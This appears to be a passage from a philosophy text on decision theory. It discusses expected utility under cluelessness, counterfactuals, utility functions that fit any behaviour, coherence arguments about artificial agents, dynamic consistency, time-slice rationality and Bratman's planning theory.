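Feldman (2006), whose theory of possible worlds appeared earlier, argues in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that this doesn't make things easier. He uses Frank Jackson's example of Dr Jill, who can give her patient drug A, B or C, or nothing. B will certainly cure him, with some side effects, and is worth 75. One of A and C would cure him completely (worth 100) and the other would kill him (−100), but she can't tell which. Giving him nothing is worth −50. If A and C are equally likely to be the cure,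 each has an expected value of 0, so she should choose B, even though she knows one of the other drugs would have a better outcome.

Feldman says this neat result depends on leaving almost everything out. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in many doses and combinations. If an outcome is a complete way the world might go, each prescription has at least thousands of possible outcomes. In one of them, the patient takes some aspirin, feels better in the morning, and conceives a child who becomes as bad as Hitler. Dr Jill has no idea what value or probability to give this outcome. To calculate expected utilities, she must consider every future that each act might lead to, whereas she would need to know only one future for each act to find the one with the best actual consequences.

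Defenders of expected utility usually say that rough estimates will do. Feldman asks why someone who cares about actual utility can't make rough estimates too. Dr Jill's original problem suggests that the two kinds of estimate can lead to very different choices. If she guesses which treatment will actually be best, she will choose A or C and run an even risk of killing her patient, whereas if she roughly estimates expected utility, she will give him B.

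Greaves adds that Dr Jill doesn't need to know the expected value of each act, only which act has the higher one. If the remote effects of two treatments cancel in expectation, she can ignore them without estimating their size. This answers Feldman in simple cases, but in complex ones the remote effects are part of the difference Dr Jill has to estimate.

Feldman also denies that people avoid blame by maximising expected utility. A drunken doctor who gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle he finds might happen to choose the drug with the highest expected utility, yet he is to blame. A careful doctor whose calculator malfunctions might choose a worse drug and be blameless. Feldman's advice for people who don't know what is right varies with the situation. They might consult an expert, follow their conscience or toss a coin, and they should calculate only occasionally.

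### Lives that nobody led

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is a fact about which act would have been best. People usually assume there is one when they defend consequentialism as a correct standard even though we can't apply it. Suppose you helped the old lady instead of going to the pub. Going to the pub has no consequences, because you didn't do it, so we have to ask what would have happened if you had gone. If chance plays a part in the world, there is often no answer. If you had gone, somebody might later have tossed a coin that nobody in fact tossed, but Hájek thinks it is not true that it would have landed heads, nor that it would have landed tails. The same applies to which children people would have conceived and to everything those children would have done.

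Determinism does not settle these questions, because "going to the pub" covers many slightly different events, and arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second might lead to a very different future from arriving after 18. You could not choose an arrival time that precisely, even if God told you which millisecond was best. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. Fixing the details of your visit would not determine the future either, because under determinism the future depends on the state of the whole world, and you are a tiny part of it.

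This threatens the idea of the best life one could have led. Imagine a retired lawyer who wonders whether she would have had a better life as a doctor. In Bricker's theory of prudence, each life-strategy leads to exactly one life. If Hájek is right, "become a doctor" doesn't lead to any particular life, and neither does any more detailed strategy that was open to her. So there may be no fact about which strategy would have given her the best life. *Probabilism* reached a similar conclusion about a person's own future choices by appealing to freedom, but Hájek's argument applies even if her choices are settled.

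Some philosophers hold that there is always a fact about what would have happened, and point out that a prediction such as "this coin will land heads" can be true even though the outcome depends on chance. Hájek replies that we can wait and see whether a prediction comes true, but nothing could make it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads. Another objection is that we normally hold most of the world fixed when we consider what would have happened. If a coin lands heads after you decline to bet on it, we say you would have won if you had bet on heads. Hájek answers that every act physically disturbs its surroundings, and that under determinism either the past or a law of nature would have had to be different for you to act otherwise. He grants that common sense accepts many claims about the near future, such as that the old lady would be happier for the next few minutes if you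 helped her. The lawyer may therefore be able to say something about how her first months at medical school would have gone, but not about the rest of that life.

Hájek proposes judging acts by the chances of their possible outcomes. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a coin but never gets to switch it on. If he had switched it on, there would have been a ½ chance of billions of people dying, though it isn't true that they would have died, because the coin might have landed either way. If such chances exist for all the outcomes that matter, every plan has an expected value again, and an agent with finitely many plans has a plan with the highest expected value. The lawyer can then ask whether medicine was the better plan when she was young, even if there is no fact about how it would have turned out.

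Chances also reduce the problem of clumsiness, because arriving a millisecond later hardly changes the chances. Hájek compares the future to dropping many balls down a board of pegs. Nobody can predict where any one ball will land, but moving the starting point to the left moves the whole pile to the left. Similarly, we can be almost certain that giving to charity has a higher expected value than going on a killing spree, without knowing what either would eventually lead to.

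The comparison is less helpful for bednets, because we don't know which way the donation moves the starting point. Hájek admits that many cases are harder than his. He also thinks that "cluelessness" is often the wrong word for complex cases. If the right act depends on the donor's own probabilities and these are imprecise, it may be indeterminate whether she should give, in which case even God couldn't tell her the answer. But if it depends on objective chances and these are precise, one option may well be better, and she doesn't know which.

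## Whether calling behaviour an optimal plan says anything, from 2012

An agent can apply expected utility theory afresh at every moment, or just once, to choose a complete table that lists a response to every situation it might meet. A contributor to the forum LessWrong pointed out in 2012 that a perfect reasoner could use such a table, and would then make only one choice in its life, which table to use. This is Savage's decision how to live, and it makes the theory hard to test. Preferences are inconsistent only if choices conflict, and an agent that chooses once has no other choices to conflict with. Someone who calls an observed life an optimal plan may therefore have said nothing about it.

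### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any agent, however foolish. Let b be its behaviour, a rule that gives the act it would do in each situation it might reach. Let a history be a complete record of how the world goes from beginning to end, including everything the agent does. A history is compatible with b if the agent does what b prescribes at every point in it. Now define a utility function for histories:

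- u(h) = 1 if h is compatible with b
- u(h) = 0 if it isn't

An agent that follows b is certain to produce a compatible history, however the chance events turn out and whatever probabilities it gives them. Its expected utility is therefore 1. No history is worth more than 1, so no plan is either, and b is an optimal plan. Step-by-step maximisation leads to the same behaviour, because the act that b prescribes keeps the agent's prospects at 1 and any other act reduces them to 0. ∎

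If the agent departs from b once, every continuation is worth 0, so from then on b only ties for best. A different utility function avoids this. Suppose the agent acts once a day and loses (½)ᵗ units of utility if it departs from b on day t. Then b is better than any other plan from every situation, even in an endless life.

The proof uses almost none of the conditions that folding back requires, so on its terms everyone has an optimal plan and carries it out. This includes the man who never opens his ever-improving bottle of wine, since an observer can assign him a utility of 1 for leaving it closed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground.

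Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, applies the same idea to an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent seems to have circular preferences, but it may instead prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. Bales concludes that if we learn only that a future artificial agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, we learn nothing about what it will do.

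Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, used the point in a dispute between two AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that people won't be able to predict any inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent, because the process that improved it would have removed plainly self-defeating behaviour. Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour fits some utility function. Ngo largely sides with Shah. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern an agent's preferences at a single time, including preferences among options it never gets, but an observer sees only actual choices, made at different times. Someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco may simply like histories in which she travels in a circle.

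### Limiting what utility can depend on

The proof works because the utility function may depend on any difference between histories. If we fix in advance what the agent cares about, its behaviour can be inconsistent with maximising expected utility. The woman choosing a holiday gave Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam utilities of 1, 3/4 and 0. If she cares only about the destination, these utilities determine her choice between any two lotteries over the cities. She should prefer Bangkok to a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. If she takes the gamble, she isn't maximising the expected value of that function.

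A similar limit makes the circular journey irrational. Suppose each city gives the traveller a fixed amount of utility for each day she is there, later days count for a little less, and each trip reduces her utility by one unit. She can always stay where she is. Let V be the value of the best life she can lead from a given city. Leaving San Francisco for San Jose is optimal only if V is at least one unit higher in San Jose. For the rest of the circle to be optimal, V must also be at least one unit higher in Berkeley than in San Jose, and at least one unit higher in San Francisco than in Berkeley. V in San Francisco would then have to exceed itself by at least three units, which is impossible, so no amounts of utility for the three cities make the circular journey optimal.

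In this argument, the traveller can earn rewards only for being in a city. If an observer may also reward acts, he can give her two units for each trip in the circle, which makes her journey optimal again. More generally, any behaviour that depends only on the agent's present state maximises some sum of rewards, because the observer can assign 1 to the act the agent would do in each state and 0 to every other act.

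One of Ngo's two objections to judging agents only by the states they bring about is that this excludes reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, but the state of the world in any one year may contain no reliable record of who read it before. A musician may want to play a whole song, and wouldn't be content to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

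The other objection is that nobody ever returns to quite the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories. If you refuse an ice cream and accept one a second later, we would normally call you inconsistent, although the second time you also remember having refused. We ignore that difference because it hardly ever matters to people, but nothing in the theory prevents it from mattering a great deal. Ngo therefore prefers to ask how far an agent is goal-directed, and to admit that this is partly a subjective judgement. (He later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad argument.)

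Adding up rewards over a life raises another problem when the agent's choices affect how long it lives. Schwarz (2024), in *Aggregating utility across time*, compares a short life with one stage worth 10 and a long life with eleven stages worth 1 each. The long life has the higher total, 11 against 10. If we subtract 2 from the value of every stage, the long life is worth −11 and the short one 8. The position of zero on the utility scale makes no difference in a single choice, but here it determines which life is better. Ranking lives by their average value avoids this problem, but it implies that a long life at −10 throughout is better than a short one at −11. It also implies that adding one miserable stage at −5 to the end of a happy life of six stages at 10 is better than adding three tolerable stages at 3, because the single stage lowers the average less.

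Schwarz concludes that utility should apply to the whole sequence of stages, because people may care about the path as well as where it ends. He thinks utilitarians should likewise evaluate whole lives instead of adding up moments. These are good reasons to let utility depend on history, but doing so brings back the freedom that made the proof possible. Restricting utility to states or sums of rewards gives the theory content but rules out some preferences that seem sensible.

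For artificial agents, training may supply a restriction. A training process that scores an agent by later results will tend to eliminate wasteful circles. This gives us a reason to expect such an agent to care about results, but the reason comes from the training, not from expected utility theory. Bales likewise holds that the theory becomes informative only once we know something about the agent's utilities, perhaps from studying current systems or from a general argument that capable agents have simple utility functions. The agent's probabilities need limits too, since strange enough beliefs could explain almost anything it did.

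### What belongs in the state

What counts as the agent's state also affects whether its plans are consistent over time. Pitis, whose consistency requirement allowed for changing discount rates, assumes that an agent's preferences among future plans depend only on its present state. Ngo's musician appears to violate this assumption, because when he is about to play the last note, he cares much more about playing it if he has played the others.

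Pitis avoids this problem by redefining the states. Two histories lead to the same new state only if they end in the same outward circumstances and the agent ranks all later plans the same way after both. Being about to play the last note after playing the rest is then a different state from being about to play it after skipping the rest, and the musician's preferences depend only on his current state. Even with finitely many outward circumstances, there may be too many new states to list.

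This method can't make every agent consistent. The agent that halves the value of everything after today plans on day 1 to wait until day 3, but on day 2 prefers not to wait. It ranks the same two plans differently on day 1 and day 2, however finely we divide the states. Its final behaviour can still be optimal for some utility function, so an observer needs evidence of both rankings to detect the conflict.

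Limiting an agent to sums of rewards rules out less than one might expect. Pitis imagines someone who will walk beside a cliff for ever, on a high, middle or low path. She can jump down a level but can't climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50 to her, the middle one 0 and the low one 100. Pitis also values several routes on which she jumps down. If we try to represent all these values with a reward for each act in each position and a constant discount factor of 0.9, and choose the rewards so that the best plans keep their original values, the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20. This reverses the order of those two paths, but the rewards still correctly identify what she should do.

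If an agent meets Pitis's conditions and has an optimal plan, there are always rewards that add up to the plan's true value when the agent follows it. Let U*(s, a) be the value of doing act a in state s and then following the optimal plan, and let U*(s′) be the value of the optimal plan from the next state s′. The reward for doing a in s is then U*(s, a) minus γ times the average of U*(s′), where γ is the discount factor. An observer who sees only the optimal plan therefore can't tell whether the agent's values really are sums of rewards.

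*Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) shows that an agent may also need to keep track of situations that never arose. Suppose a reservoir manager must keep the risk of ending the year with no water to at most 10%. The spring is equally likely to be wet or dry. Selling water in summer earns 10 units and is safe after a wet spring, but after a dry one it leaves the reservoir empty 20% of the time.

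In January, the best plan is to sell whatever happens. The total risk is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20% = 10%, which is just within the limit. But if the spring is dry and the manager solves the problem again with the same limit, she faces a risk of 20% and can't sell. Her tastes haven't changed and she has learned nothing that her plan didn't allow for.

Carpentier and colleagues restore consistency by letting each decision depend on both the actual water level and the probabilities that the plan had given to all the possible levels. The manager can then count the dry spring as half of a larger risk that is still within the limit. They admit that applying the same limit at every date is a naive way to set up the later problems, and that calculating with whole probability distributions is intractable in practice.

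An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need this. She would assign a loss to an empty reservoir instead of limiting its probability. If the loss is 40 units, selling after a dry spring is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, whether she works it out in January or in June. The manager with the limit is more like Frieda, because both care about risks that have already passed. We can make either woman consistent by including those risks in her state, but if we may include anything in the state, we can make nearly every agent consistent.

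### Whether avoiding sure losses is enough

Some writers on artificial intelligence hope to show that an advanced agent must maximise expected utility, without assuming what it cares about. They argue that somebody could otherwise lead it through a series of trades to a sure loss, which a capable agent wouldn't allow. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem supports this, including those often cited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, and doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does connect maximising expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

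Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank its long-lost wedding album against a Fabergé egg, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg.

Such an agent may be exploitable, because it can lose money without acting against its preferences. It has the egg and the dollar, and can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that it can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

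The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what trades are coming, predicts its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A, can now have B or C, and prefers B to C. The policy could make it act against that preference only by ruling out B as worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would be worse than A too. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and wouldn't have turned A down.

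An agent that follows this policy has to take account of its past. If another agent with the same preferences is offered the album or the egg but never turned down the dollar, it is free to take the egg. Hammond rules out such differences from the start when he argues that consistent choosers must maximise expected utility. So Thornley's policy shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility, but only if its past refusals can affect what it should do now.

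Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if preferences are just dispositions to choose, and he needs only that sense of preference to predict behaviour. He reads Thornley as asking instead whether agents will really decide by maximising expected utility. But Bales finds no such argument for continuity. Someone who won't accept even the tiniest risk of a terrible outcome may pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one, which may be unwise but isn't a sure loss.

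Bales also doubts that capable agents will always avoid sure losses. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards survive in a ruthless environment despite this. Consistent preferences also give limited protection, because someone can still exploit an agent by lying to it, threatening it, or knowing more about the stock market. Making preferences fully consistent takes computation and effort that might be better used elsewhere. Bales thinks it more plausible that pressure to avoid losses moves artificial agents some way towards maximising, especially in situations they often meet.

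### Choosing one's successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a forum post, gives a proof that doesn't rely on losses. It concerns a leader who must choose a successor before anyone knows what problem the successor will face. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a candidate would produce the same results as she would in every possible problem, her choice leads to the same overall probability of each result as choosing that candidate would.

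Frieda, who has the common preferences in Allais's problem, fails this test. In the version where the first 89 tickets pay nothing, she prefers the gamble on five million before she knows anything about her ticket. If she then learned that her ticket wasn't one of those 89, she would take the certain million instead. So if a successor will make that later choice, she appoints someone bolder than herself, who will take the gamble.

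The proof makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible outcomes, fixed in advance, and a fixed, finite number of acts in each problem, with at least two.
- The leader is a "consequentialist" in a special sense. The probabilities with which she chooses each act depend only on the ordered list of lotteries that the acts offer. An agent who always picks the first act on the list counts, as does one who picks at random.
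- The chance of each problem doesn't depend on which successor she appoints.
- She must be stable however many problems the successor might face.

Under these assumptions, an agent is reflectively stable if and only if it maximises expected utility, except that it may need a second utility function to break ties in the first, a third to break ties in the second, and so on. This is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's result because it allows for someone who cares first about one thing and uses everything else only to break ties.

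The theorem has content because it fixes the outcomes in advance. An agent that always picks the first act isn't stable, because it would appoint the first candidate as its successor even if only the second behaved as it does. But the second assumption also rules out Thornley's policy, because that policy's choices depend partly on options the agent turned down earlier. The third assumption fails when a predictor sets the problem based on who will face it. The post suggests that something similar to the theorem might apply within one mind, where adopting a plan is a way of choosing one's own successor. It acknowledges that real thinking differs from the model in many ways. For instance, a thought can improve the thinker's predictions, and people may have preferences about the thoughts themselves.

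### An agent at a moment

If an agent's later self is a kind of successor, perhaps nothing obliges her earlier and later selves to agree. In 2015 the philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss both defended a view of this kind, called time-slice rationality. They hold that what it is rational for a person to do or believe at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. According to Moss, a person may be rational overall, but only because her acts and opinions are rational at the times they occur. Hedden adds that a person should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

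One argument for time-slice rationality comes from puzzles about personal identity. If someone divided into two people, it would be unclear which of them, if either, had to stick to her earlier opinions. Time-slice rationality lets us say what each should believe without settling which of them, if either, is the original person. Another argument is that a person can't be guided by an opinion or decision she no longer has any trace of.

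Hedden thinks that any body of evidence supports just one set of beliefs, so a person who forgets nothing will still end up with the beliefs that conditioning would have given her. But she has them because her present evidence supports them. He also thinks that a series of choices can lead to a sure loss without any irrationality. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people can each choose rationally and both do worse than they could have done, and on Hedden's view the same can happen to one person choosing at two different times.

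Schwarz reaches a similar position from decision theory. He agrees that an agent should treat her future self as she would treat someone else. He also thinks that the preferences relevant to a choice are those she has when she makes it. He concludes that every decision is one-shot. Her later choices are part of the circumstances she is uncertain about, like the weather, and the outcomes include whatever she now cares about in the whole sequence.

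Schwarz's agent makes many decisions, each complete in itself, rather than Savage's single decision covering its whole life. The two approaches can still lead to the same acts in a finite decision tree. If the agent's tastes will stay the same and it expects to choose well later, treating its later choices as circumstances is the same as folding back. If it expects to choose badly, as Professor Procrastinate does, it takes that into account and declines the invitation.

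But a person's later choices can depend on her present decision far more than the weather does. The forgetful person who had to choose left or right twice could get stuck with the worse pair by treating her other choice as fixed. Schwarz's agent can take into account any influence she knows about, but if she regards her later self as a stranger, she may overlook how much of her later behaviour she can settle by deciding now.

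### Whether plans have authority

Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that making up one's mind has a larger role in rational life than this. People have limited time and attention, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. Someone who decides in March to spend July in Lisbon can book a flat, tell her colleagues, and stop thinking about holidays in Norway. Her plan requires her to work out how to get there and rules out conflicting options. If she reconsidered every morning, neither she nor anyone else could rely on her being in Lisbon.

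A maximiser can accept most of this. Losing the deposit on the flat, disrupting the colleagues' arrangements and having to think again are all consequences of abandoning a plan, so expected utility theory often recommends keeping to it. The disagreement is about cases in which none of these consequences determines whether to keep to the plan.

Suppose a student finds medicine and law incomparable, and starts medicine. Two years later she still has no preference between finishing her degree and switching to law. Either choice is permissible each time, but if she switches, she will have started law two years late, when she could have had what she prefers, starting it at once. Bratman calls such aimless changes "brute shuffling", and thinks a person who wants to govern her own life over time has a reason to avoid them. Under Thornley's policy, she would also stay in medicine. A time-slice theorist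 can reply that if she now cares about governing her life over time, that concern is among her present preferences, and if she doesn't, her earlier decision gives her no reason to stay.

Bratman doesn't think a planner should always stick to her plan. In the 1990s he suggested that she should ask how she will feel about her choice when the plan is finished. In the toxin puzzle, someone who drinks the toxin after receiving the million will wish she hadn't, so she has no reason of this kind to drink it. Someone who resists a passing temptation may well be glad afterwards. The agent that halves the future could have this kind of reason to wait on day 2, if by day 3 it will be glad to have waited for the 15 units. Bratman's planner therefore sticks to fewer plans than an agent who follows McClennen's resolute choice. A time-slice theorist would still ask why tomorrow's gladness should count today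 if the agent doesn't care about it today.

If Bratman is right, calling someone's behaviour the execution of a plan can be informative even when calling it optimal isn't. Two students might both stay in medicine, one because she has settled on becoming a doctor, and the other because he thinks law is exactly as good and hasn't bothered to switch. Their behaviour so far is the same, and the proof provides a utility function that fits both. But if a law school offered each a small scholarship, the second would leave, and the first probably wouldn't reconsider.
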